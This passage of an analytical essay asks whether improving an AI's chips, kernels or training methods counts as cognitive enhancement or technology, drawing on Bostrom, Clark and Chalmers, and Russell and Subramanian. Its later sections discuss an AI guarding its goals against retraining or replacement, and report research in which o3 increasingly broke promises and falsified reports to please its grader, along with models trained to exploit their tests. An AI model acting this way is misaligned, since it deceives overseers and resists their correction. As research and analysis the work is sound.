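These experiments were small. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and the networks in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. To reach the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 100,000 times as many as in their largest runs.

Over that distance, a small error in an exponent produces a very large error in the estimated gain. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value, gave total gains from 485 to 35,860. Holding the constant A fixed instead gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million. The first method is the fairer test because the second also changes the predictions at scales where measurements already existed.

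The comparison may also understate how well the LSTM can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The study included no experiments on training data, and it stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

The figure of 3,360 is therefore very uncertain. The growth of the Transformer's advantage is better established, because the rise from 7.9 to 29 happened within the experiments. That rise shows that A can depend on C, even if nobody knows exactly how much it did in the largest models.

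### What falling prices measure

Outsiders can observe prices more easily than operations, but prices reflect even more causes. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

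Better chips, better algorithms and business decisions can all help lower the price of a given score. Roodman and Bye find that this price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that prices for models at the frontier of cost and performance fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at models with openly available weights, which any company can run and sell access to, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 a year to algorithms.

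The algorithms' share is what remains after dividing the total gain by the hardware gain. For example, if the price of using open models fell 4.2-fold in a year and hardware became 1.4 times cheaper, the remainder would be 3. If hardware had actually become 1.8 times cheaper, the remainder would drop to 2.3, even without any new evidence about algorithms. "Algorithms" here also includes better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

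### Why keep separate accounts?

Even if nobody can divide the gains exactly, hardware and software may differ in other important ways. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that could speed up AI development. In each, better AI improves one of the inputs to making AI, which leads to still better AI.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Room for improvement |
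|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other methods | About 3 months to train a new model | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Many months to make a stock of new chips | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | The number of chips and factories | Years to build new factories | 10⁵-fold |

The last column contains judgments that Forethought itself calls "very rough". The essay's summary gives 10¹³ for software instead of 10¹². About five of the 12 powers of ten come from assuming that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations, whereas a human brain performs only about 10²⁴ while learning. The other seven are a guess about how far software could improve beyond the brain.

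For chips, Forethought expects perhaps a 100-fold improvement from current technology and the rest from approaching a physical limit on the energy needed per operation. The estimate for production assumes energy captured on Earth, and using the sun's entire output would raise it by another factor of 10⁹. Multiplying the three estimates gives 10²³, but that total holds only if the gains are independent, an assumption that was also a problem for effective compute.

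The delays are easier to defend because they come from visible steps, such as training a model or building a factory. Staff at AI companies could run the software loop on chips they already have, and Forethought thinks it would most likely start in the United States. But chip technology also depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where engineers often pass on specialised knowledge in person. Chip production also requires mining, construction and energy, which would give countries such as China and the Gulf states a larger role.

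A government that wanted to slow the software loop would have to deal with a few AI companies and whoever owns their chips, while more governments and companies would have some influence over the other two loops.

The loops affect one another. If algorithms improved in the past largely because training runs kept growing, a software loop with a fixed stock of chips might be slower than past progress would lead us to expect. Forethought notes that the evidence could also support the opposite conclusion, since larger training runs may reveal algorithms that nobody could have found at a smaller scale. In that case, the past would be a poor guide to how much software could still improve.

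The number of loops is also partly a choice. Forethought calls its division into three "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and suggests ways to subdivide them. Some improvements made after training take only days. An existing factory can often produce a new chip design right away, while a new chipmaking machine has to be built and installed first. Algorithms adapted to new hardware would be among the slowest software improvements, because they have to wait for the hardware.

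The delays are a matter of fact, however the credit is divided. Suppose the algorithm in the earlier example is ready in January and the chip arrives in December. The system is three times as productive for most of the year and ten times as productive after that. These dates are the same whether the chip deserves credit for a factor of 2, 2.6 or 3.3, and a competitor or regulator may care more about the dates than about the credit.

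But the delays depend on whether an improvement is to hardware or software, not on whether it counts as technological perfection or cognitive enhancement. A new chip takes months to manufacture whether it will run an AI model or control a drone's motors. A better training method may be ready much sooner than a better AI chip, yet an AI could pursue both to think better.

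## Where the AI ends and its tools begin

The simplest way to separate Bostrom's two goals may be to ask what an improvement changes. If it changes the agent itself, it is cognitive enhancement, and if it changes anything else, it is technology. This test works fairly well for people. Someone who learns to concentrate for longer has improved their own mind, while someone who buys a better drill has improved their tools.

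An AI has nothing like skin to separate it from its tools. Its weights are a file that does nothing until a chip runs it, and copies of that file may be running on thousands of chips at once. Philosophers and computer scientists have several accounts of what belongs to an agent or its mind, most of them written for other purposes. These accounts differ on whether a chip, a kernel or a training method is part of the AI or one of its tools.

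### The extended mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's mind can include things outside the body. One of its examples is the video game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can press a button to rotate a shape on the screen, or imagine the rotation. Pressing the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose it, while imagining the rotation takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their heads.

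Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull.

Under the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head. The person's connection to it must also be reliable, so a calculator they always carry is more likely to count than one they borrowed once.

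The paper's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They point out that he nearly always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and accepted its contents when he wrote them down.

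The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a mind's processing can extend to a tool, such as a calculator, from the more contentious claim that its beliefs can extend to one, such as a notebook. The case for counting a chip as part of an AI rests mainly on the first claim. All of a model's multiplications happen on a chip, and a kernel directs them, so if the model thinks at all, it does so there. A data centre may send successive requests to different chips, but Clark and Chalmers require only that the relevant capacities are generally available when needed.

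Under the parity principle, the chip and the kernel are therefore both part of the mind, but the training method is not. Clark and Chalmers are concerned with things that play an active part in thinking as it happens, and the training method was used before the model answered its first question. Only the resulting weights take part now.

Clark and Chalmers distinguish actions that help someone think from actions that change the world because the change itself is wanted, such as filling a hole in a dam with cement. A chip that controls a drone's motors serves the second kind of action, so it remains a tool. The closest match to Otto's notebook is the software that let GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning between moves on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

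### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke against Clark, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it is connected to one. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for instance, but is not part of the muscle.

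Adams and Aizawa hold that whether an object takes part in thinking depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that thinking consists of certain causal processes involving non-derived content, which means that at least some of the representations have their meaning without any social convention. A thought about a tree has its meaning without anyone agreeing on it, unlike a stop sign, which means "stop" because people agreed that it should. They believe that, as a matter of fact, such processes happen in brains and do not extend into people's tools.

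Clark had already offered the counterexample of someone who reasons about sets by picturing overlapping circles. The overlap gets its meaning from convention, yet the picturing is surely part of the person's thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that circles on paper get their meaning from convention, but that this doesn't show that mental images do too.

Clark had also suggested that notebooks and biological memory might follow common principles at a sufficiently abstract level. Adams and Aizawa answer that brains process information differently from consumer electronics, including personal computers, and that this is why brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars. Computers now do all three, so these abilities are no longer evidence of a difference, though computers may still do them differently from brains.

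In a later reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to miscommunication on both sides. He argues that Adams and Aizawa's positive proposal would count against extended minds only if combined with further claims that he finds implausible. Kirchhoff also criticizes the parity principle, arguing in *Extended cognition and constitution* that it either lets too much into the mind or leads to a stalemate over how finely to describe what each part does. For example, a notebook and a memory both store addresses when described coarsely, but a finer description would reveal many differences.

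The joke that a pencil thinks because it is coupled to a mathematician is a weaker objection to counting an AI's chip as part of the AI. A mathematician who puts down the pencil can still think, but an AI's weights compute nothing without a chip, so there is no thinking agent before the chip is added. The objection works better against the checking tools an AI uses when it rewrites a circuit, since the AI could go on working without them, though less reliably.

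The requirement of non-derived content is harder for an AI to meet. A model's tokens get their ordinary meanings from human convention, and it is an open question whether the numbers inside the model have any meaning independent of that convention. If they don't, then by Adams and Aizawa's standard nothing in the system is cognitive, and improving even the model's weights would not be cognitive enhancement.

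### Enhancement from outside

Three years before his list of goals, Bostrom co-wrote *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009), which defines cognitive enhancement for people as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities through "improvement or augmentation of internal or external information processing systems". Bostrom and Sandberg deliberately include external systems such as pen and paper, calculators and personal computers, and they rank the World Wide Web and e-mail among the most powerful enhancement software so far.

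Under this definition, we don't have to decide whether a chip is inside or outside an AI. Improving the chip counts as cognitive enhancement either way, if it improves a core capacity. Bostrom and Sandberg list perception, attention, understanding, memory and the use of information to guide behaviour as core capacities, and they exclude narrow skills and specialised knowledge.

A faster chip or kernel is a very general improvement because it speeds up everything a model does. It is less clear that speed alone amplifies a capacity, but Bostrom and Sandberg seem willing to count it, since they list reaction time among the things the drug modafinil improves. Training a model only to call software functions correctly would probably be too narrow to count as enhancement, even though it changes the weights. The definition can therefore include a change to the chip and exclude a change to the model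 itself, while a boundary drawn around the agent would suggest the opposite.

The definition also suggests why a chip fits both of Bostrom's goals. Enhancement is the effect on the mind, and the improved system produces that effect. Both descriptions can be true at once, as with a calculator, which is technology that enhances its owner's arithmetic.

A training method raises a different problem, which Bostrom and Sandberg discuss in relation to embryo selection. Parents who choose one embryo over another bring about a different person, who may have greater abilities than the one they would otherwise have had, but they don't make any existing person cleverer. Similarly, training a successor from scratch doesn't make the old model more capable. Bostrom and Sandberg add that after some genetic changes to an embryo, it might be unclear whether the result was a new individual or the same one modified.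 It may be just as unclear whether fine-tuning produces a new model or modifies the existing one, especially if the changes are large.

### The program and the machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), divide a physical agent more formally into an architecture, which here means the machine, and a program that runs on it. They wanted a standard of good behaviour that a real computer could meet. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action immediately, but a real computer needs time to work out which action is best. A chess program that tried to search every line of play to the end would lose on the clock long before it found the right move.

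They therefore ask which program does best on a given machine. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of what happens when program l runs on machine M in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l, among those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

An example from the paper shows what the machine contributes. An agent has three procedures for making a decision. The quick one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one 5 seconds and 0.5, and the slow one 7 seconds and 0.7. The program runs them in that order until a deadline interrupts it, then uses the best result so far. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

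The quick procedure finishes after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7, while the slow one would need until 14. The agent therefore has a 20% chance of having no result, a 50% chance of a result worth 0.2 and a 30% chance of one worth 0.5. The average is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now suppose the same program runs on a machine that is twice as fast. The procedures finish after 1, 3.5 and 7 seconds, and the average becomes

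0.25 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.435

The agent's decisions are much better on average, although nobody has changed a line of its program.

The best program can also depend on the machine. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the deadline always falls at 6 seconds, the agent should run only the best procedure that can finish in time.

| Procedure | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
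|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 0 (misses the deadline) | 0.7 |

The medium procedure is best on the original machine, and the slow procedure is best on the faster machine. If an agent buys the faster machine but keeps running the medium procedure, it gains nothing. If it switches to the slow procedure without the faster machine, it does worse than before. The agent needs both changes to get from 0.5 to 0.7.

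Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as fixed because, as they put it, designers have control over programs. A company that designs its own chips also controls the machine. It could search for the combination of program and machine with the highest value after subtracting the machine's cost. A better chip and a better program are both ways to raise that net value.

The division between program and machine therefore falls within the agent, not between the agent and its tools. The chip is part of the machine. The kernel is part of the program if the program is everything that runs on the chip, but part of the machine if the program is just the weights and the layout of the layers. The mathematics works either way. A training method is one way to look for a good program and is outside the agent.

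### A measure without a clock

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They represent an agent, π, as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment gives out rewards that add up to at most 1. The agent's score is

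Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in each. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it could do nothing in all the environments that are not chess.

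The formula contains no term for computing time, because the environment waits for the agent to act. A model that answers in a second gets the same score as one that gives the same answers after a year. The chess program that loses on the clock would be a perfect player by this measure. Legg and Hutter left computing time out deliberately because they object to making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and every possible future. No computer could run AIXI, whereas Russell and Subramanian's best program can by definition run on the machine in question.

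Of all these accounts, Legg and Hutter's comes closest to clearly separating enhancement from technology. A faster chip or kernel that leaves every answer unchanged adds nothing to the agent's score, while a training method that produces different weights can raise it. But a faster chip or kernel can also count as enhancement if the agent uses the time saved to consider more plans and so gives different answers, because the agent is then a different rule for choosing actions and its score may rise.

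Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Different weights would change which agents score well, but the formula would still not measure computing time.

### Telling agents apart by their goals

Bostrom suggests a very different boundary in his 2012 discussion of goal-content integrity. Advanced software agents might be able to change bodies, copy themselves, swap memories, download skills and redesign how they think, so a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate individuals. For some purposes, he writes, it might be better to distinguish the processes in it by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies, personalities, memories or abilities.

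If an agent is such a thread, its chip and kernel are clearly not part of its core, but neither are its abilities. An agent that replaced its whole cognitive architecture would be the same agent as long as it still wanted the same things. Better thinking would then be a better means to the agent's goals, as a better drill is, and every cognitive enhancement would also be an improvement in the agent's tools.

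This boundary also determines whether a successor counts as the same agent. A newly trained model would be the same agent if it had the old model's final goals, even if it shared none of its weights. Fine-tuning that changed those goals would produce a different agent, even if it barely changed the weights.

The answer is hard to use in practice because developers have no reliable way to read a model's final goals. It can also give odd results, since two rival AIs that both want to count the grains of sand on the same island might belong to one thread even if neither had heard of the other. Bostrom limits his suggestion to some purposes. Grouping the two AIs may be reasonable for predicting how they would behave if they met, but it would be a poor way to decide who owns a chip.

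The table shows how each account would answer the question of whether a better chip, kernel or training method improves the agent itself.

| Account | Chip | Kernel | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers: whatever reliably does the thinking | Yes | Yes | Only through the weights it produces |
| Bostrom and Sandberg: core capacities, by internal or external means | Probably | Probably | Yes for an existing model, no for a successor |
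| Russell and Subramanian: program plus machine | Yes, as machine | Yes, as either | Only through the program it finds |
| Legg and Hutter: the rule for choosing actions | Only if the answers improve | Only if the answers improve | Yes, if the new weights do better |
| Bostrom (2012): final goals | No | No | No |

Only Legg and Hutter's account places the chip outside the agent and the model's abilities inside it, and only while the model's answers stay the same. Every account treats the kernel nearly the same way as the chip, although the kernel is software and the chip is hardware.

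### Whose hardware is it?

The AI that does the improving may not be the one that benefits, though the accounts so far assume it is. When OpenAI began using o3-mini to help design the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, the model was running on other hardware, which its work did not change. The finished chips will probably run models that OpenAI had not trained when the design work began.

By Clark and Chalmers's standard, Jalapeño was never part of o3-mini's mind, because it played no part in the model's thinking. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, o3-mini's program and machine both stayed the same. The later models could be the same agent as o3-mini only on Bostrom's goal-based view, and only if they share its final goals. There is no good evidence that they do. Saying that the model improved "its own hardware" is therefore wrong if the phrase means the chips o3-mini ran on. It makes more sense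 if it means the hardware of o3-mini's successors or of OpenAI.

The models that improve chips may increasingly be different from the models that benefit. OpenAI is working with Synopsys to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use chip-design tools as expert designers do. Such a specialised model would presumably work mostly on chips for other models. Once AMD sells chips with the improvements that OpenAI's models found, its other customers will benefit too, even though their models had no part in the work.

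A company is a better candidate for the agent that improves itself, since it lasts from one generation of models and chips to the next. Bostrom and Sandberg say that much of human cognition is distributed across many minds, and they count tools for working together as enhancements. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mental states could not partly consist of another's. If OpenAI's engineers, models and chips together count as one agent, then Jalapeño is part of that agent's hardware and can help it think faster, even though the chip came too late for o3-mini.

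Google's Jeff Dean spoke of "TPU brains" helping to design "next-generation TPU bodies". His brain and body correspond roughly to Russell and Subramanian's program and machine. Because the bodies are "next-generation", the brain that helps design one need not be the brain that later runs on it. Google stays the same from one generation to the next, and AlphaEvolve works on more of Google than its AI chips. In the post that quotes Dean, Google DeepMind reports under the heading of AI infrastructure that AlphaEvolve cut the surplus data written to storage by Spanner, the company's database system, by 20%. That makes Spanner a better tool for Google, whether or not any AI uses it to think.

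## Whether the label changes what an AI would want

Even if nobody can say exactly where an AI ends and its tools begin, Bostrom's two goals might still differ in practice, because an agent might have good reason to pursue one and no reason to pursue the other.

### When each goal is worth pursuing

Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to seek cognitive enhancement, but only where it is useful to them. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Thinking and learning also take time, effort and storage, so an agent may prefer less of them if they require too much of these resources. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

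Even inconsistent beliefs may not be worth correcting. A bookmaker could offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that each look favourable to it but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets is at little risk of this and might save effort by leaving its beliefs alone.

Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would be enormously valuable to an agent that had fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and be able to shape the future as it preferred.

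Better technology is worth adopting only if its benefits outweigh the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with existing technology. Whether they do depends on whose goals we consider. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them because the looms made their skills obsolete. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to perfect the technologies that would help it shape the world, though it might not develop some, such as any that would make a rebellion easier.

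In some cases only one of the goals applies. Suppose that an AI wants to build a bridge and needs both a good plan and the equipment to carry it out. If the two are independent,

chance of success = chance of a good plan × chance of carrying it out

An AI that always plans perfectly but has no suitable factory might have a 20% chance of success (1.0 × 0.2). Better thinking can't help it, but a factory that raised the second number to 0.8 would raise its chance to 80%. A well-equipped AI with bad judgment might also have a 20% chance (0.2 × 1.0), and a better factory wouldn't help it. For these two AIs, the labels correctly describe what each one lacks.

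Chips and kernels are harder to classify, but an AI can still have reason to want them as technology and little reason to want them as cognitive enhancement. If an AI can put all its difficult questions to a stronger model that gives reliable advice, it has little reason to think better, but a kernel that did its remaining work with half the electricity would still be useful. The reverse can also happen. If an engineer runs a chip at twice the power to make it 1.5 times as fast, each computation takes about a third more energy, but the AI may reach a better decision before a deadline. Even this could count as better technology if the timely decision is worth more than the extra electricity, since Bostrom's definition concerns valued outputs.

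| Improvement | Reason to want it as cognitive enhancement | Costs it has to repay as technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | More thinking would change the AI's decisions | Design, months of manufacture and new kernels |
| Kernel | More thinking would change the AI's decisions | Searching for it and testing that it is correct |
| Training method | A new model would make better decisions for the AI | Experiments and a training run |

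An agent deciding whether to make one of these improvements would need both columns to weigh the benefits against the costs. It would also count any electricity it saved as a benefit. It could then decide from the total, without knowing which of Bostrom's goals each benefit belonged to.

### The case for merging the goals

This suggests that the labels are only bookkeeping. If U measures how well an agent achieves its final goals, and the agent measures costs in the same units, it has reason to make an improvement when

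E[U with the improvement] − E[U without it] > cost

The left-hand side of the formula can be large because the agent makes better decisions, because it gets more from its electricity, or both. An observer who used only this formula would still predict that the perfect planner would want a factory and that the well-equipped AI would want better judgment. The observer bases these predictions on what each agent has and what it is trying to do, so merging the two goals doesn't make them less accurate.

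Tarsney (2025) uses an even broader category, power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but adds that the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. A single goal of "improvement" could have the same problem. It would cover both a new chip and a new training run without predicting which an AI would choose, though Bostrom's two labels don't predict this either.

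Keeping the goals separate can also lead to double counting. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI would pursue cognitive enhancement, and the same chance for technological perfection and for resource acquisition. If the three were independent, the chance that it would pursue at least one would be

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

But if all three were the same action, such as building a data centre full of better chips, the chance would still be 70%. Listing that action under three headings makes the case for convergence look broader than it is. Someone could make the same mistake with evidence by counting OpenAI's Jalapeño chip twice, once as a sign that AI will seek better technology and again as a sign that it will seek to think better.

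Bostrom could reasonably reply that he offered the entries as categories in which to look for convergent goals and never combined them in this way. Categories can overlap and still be useful for that search. Giving each entry its own argument also has some benefit, because a critic who showed that most agents had no use for better judgment would still have to explain why they wouldn't want cheaper computation.

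### The case for keeping them apart

Those who think the distinction is real can point out that better thinking helps with an unusually wide range of tasks. A better drill helps an agent drill holes, while better judgment helps it decide what to build, whether it needs a drill and what to improve next. An agent might therefore want to improve its thinking first, even if a better tool offered a larger immediate gain.

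This is a good reason to treat an AI's thinking differently from its drills, but a weaker reason to treat a training method differently from a chip. A faster chip also helps with every later decision where the AI could use more time.

A better reason is that an improvement might change the agent's goals. Bostrom's list also includes goal-content integrity. He argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal that took a lot of resources to store and would hardly ever matter.

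An agent would rarely have a reason to accept an accidental change to its aims. Training a new model or fine-tuning an existing one can cause such a change. A kernel that preserves a model's outputs leaves its weights unchanged, so its aims stay the same.

### Would an AI want to retrain itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib challenges the common assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. People worry that a more capable AI could harm them if its goals differed from theirs, and Salib argues that an AI considering whether to create a more capable AI would have the same worry. He treats words such as "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that AIs act as if they had reasons.

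An AI could train its successor with the same objective function, the formula that scored the AI's own behaviour during training, but the successor might not share its goals. A model can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied a high score. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key led to more reward. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

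Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has come to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It trains a successor with the same objective function, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure because the successor would use up metal that could have been bent. The first AI can't give the successor its real goal directly, because that goal is spread across billions of weights in a form nobody knows how to read.

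Making exact copies of itself would let an AI avoid new training, but it might create rivals. If the AI wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, each copy will want to maximise its own amount.

Salib considers better hardware a "relatively limited and low-risk" form of self-improvement, but he sees two difficulties. The AI might have to do many things in the physical world, such as building a semiconductor factory, and people could notice and stop it. A very large increase in speed might also change its priorities. For example, an emulation of a human brain that ran much faster than the original would find the outside world extremely slow and would probably become a very different person.

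Salib argues that whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. An AI that recognises the risk first will put off improving itself until it can deal with that risk. One that learns to control its successors' goals before it recognises the risk never has to pause. Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk first, because this seems to require only part of the understanding needed for the other two abilities. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs could decide.

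AI progress hasn't levelled off, and METR found that it sped up at Anthropic. But people directed that work, so it is weak evidence about what AIs would choose for themselves.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It also suggests that AIs may eventually learn to understand and edit their own weights, or to build a successor that is much easier to understand. Either ability would make it easier for an AI to pass on its goals, and Salib agrees that an AI that could pass on its goals would have no reason to avoid improving itself.

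Before then, the choice depends on the size of the risk. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of achieving its goal as it is. A more capable successor would have a 90% chance if it shared the goal and no chance if it didn't. If p is the probability that the successor shares the goal, retraining is worthwhile when

0.9 × p > 0.5

so p must be more than about 56%. But if the AI expects a rival to overtake it, or its developers to replace it, its chance of success without retraining might be only 10%. Retraining would then be worthwhile whenever p was above about 11%. Competition could therefore push an AI into a gamble that it would otherwise refuse. Salib replies that AIs might be able to agree not to race one another, and cites findings in game theory that suggest they could cooperate more easily than people do.

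A correct kernel makes this calculation much simpler because it leaves the AI's goal unchanged, so the gain only has to outweigh the resources spent on it. An AI can also improve a chip without building a factory, as OpenAI's models did when they worked on the circuit designs for a chip that existing companies manufactured. An AI that was wary of retraining could therefore still have good reason to seek faster chips and kernels, which Salib's argument largely doesn't rule out. It could use the extra speed to think for longer.

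In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler question whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't involve failing to take the means to any goal the agent has at the time, because it pursues the old goal before the change and the new one afterwards. If they are right, an agent could let training change its goals without being irrational. But an AI deciding whether to retrain still has its old goal, and it can compare how likely each option is to achieve that goal, as in the calculation above. That seems enough to give it a reason for caution, even if ignoring the reason would not be irrational in their sense.

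### How training can change what a model aims at

Salib's argument depends on the claim that training meant to make a model more capable can also change what it pursues, and there is now some evidence for this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model increasingly did what it believed would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

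This is difficult to measure because a model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of each version of o3 and trained both on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain feature in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure was

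grader gap = how often the feature appears if the grader likes it − how often it appears if the grader dislikes it

They also used this method to test honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
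|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In the coding tests, the researchers also set authorities other than the grader against each other. Those gaps stayed comparatively flat during training, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

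Training a model to cheat can have an even larger effect. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its tests had an average grader gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 also trained to cheat, so the size of the effect probably depends on how thoroughly a model learns to cheat.

These results don't show that o3 acquired a new final goal. A model might follow its grader for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both. The trend also varied in strength between tasks. But the run was meant to improve o3's abilities, and by the end the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed would earn a reward. An AI with a goal to protect would have much more reason to worry about going through a similar run than about moving to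 a faster chip.

This risk would give an agent a real reason to treat training methods differently from chips and kernels. But Bostrom's headings don't follow that division, since a better chip and a better training method can each serve both of his goals. Some clear cases of cognitive enhancement also carry little of this risk, such as the software that let GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning between moves.

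Some cases fall in between. For example, rounding a model's weights to 4 bits could, in principle, change its goals as well as the accuracy of its answers.

### What critics of convergence say about each goal

The discussion so far assumes that most agents would want better thinking and better technology if they didn't have to give up too much to get them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests this assumption by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow asks whether Sia would be more likely to make some choices than others.

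He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. If Sia wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would waste time improving her mind or developing new technology first.

Gallow proves that if Sia has two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose those with predictable results. If an option has possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the spread in how much Sia might value it is proportional to

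√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

This value is 1 for an option with a single certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

Suppose Sia can leave herself as she is, install a chip with one predictable result, or start a training run with four equally likely results. If her desires for each outcome follow the same normal distribution, she has about a 36% chance of choosing each of the first two and a 28% chance of choosing the training run.

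Gallow concludes that unpredictability may make Sia slightly less likely to seek either cognitive or technological enhancement. He points out that she would not know what she would choose after improving her mind. But how predictable an improvement is depends more on what it changes than on which of Bostrom's headings it falls under. The effects of a kernel that gives the same answers using fewer resources are quite predictable, unlike those of a new model.

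Gallow also finds some support for convergence. Sia tends to preserve her desires and to make choices that leave more choices open. For example, suppose she sees five prizes, one a day, and must stop once she takes one. The first is her favourite only one time in five, so she has an 80% chance of waiting.

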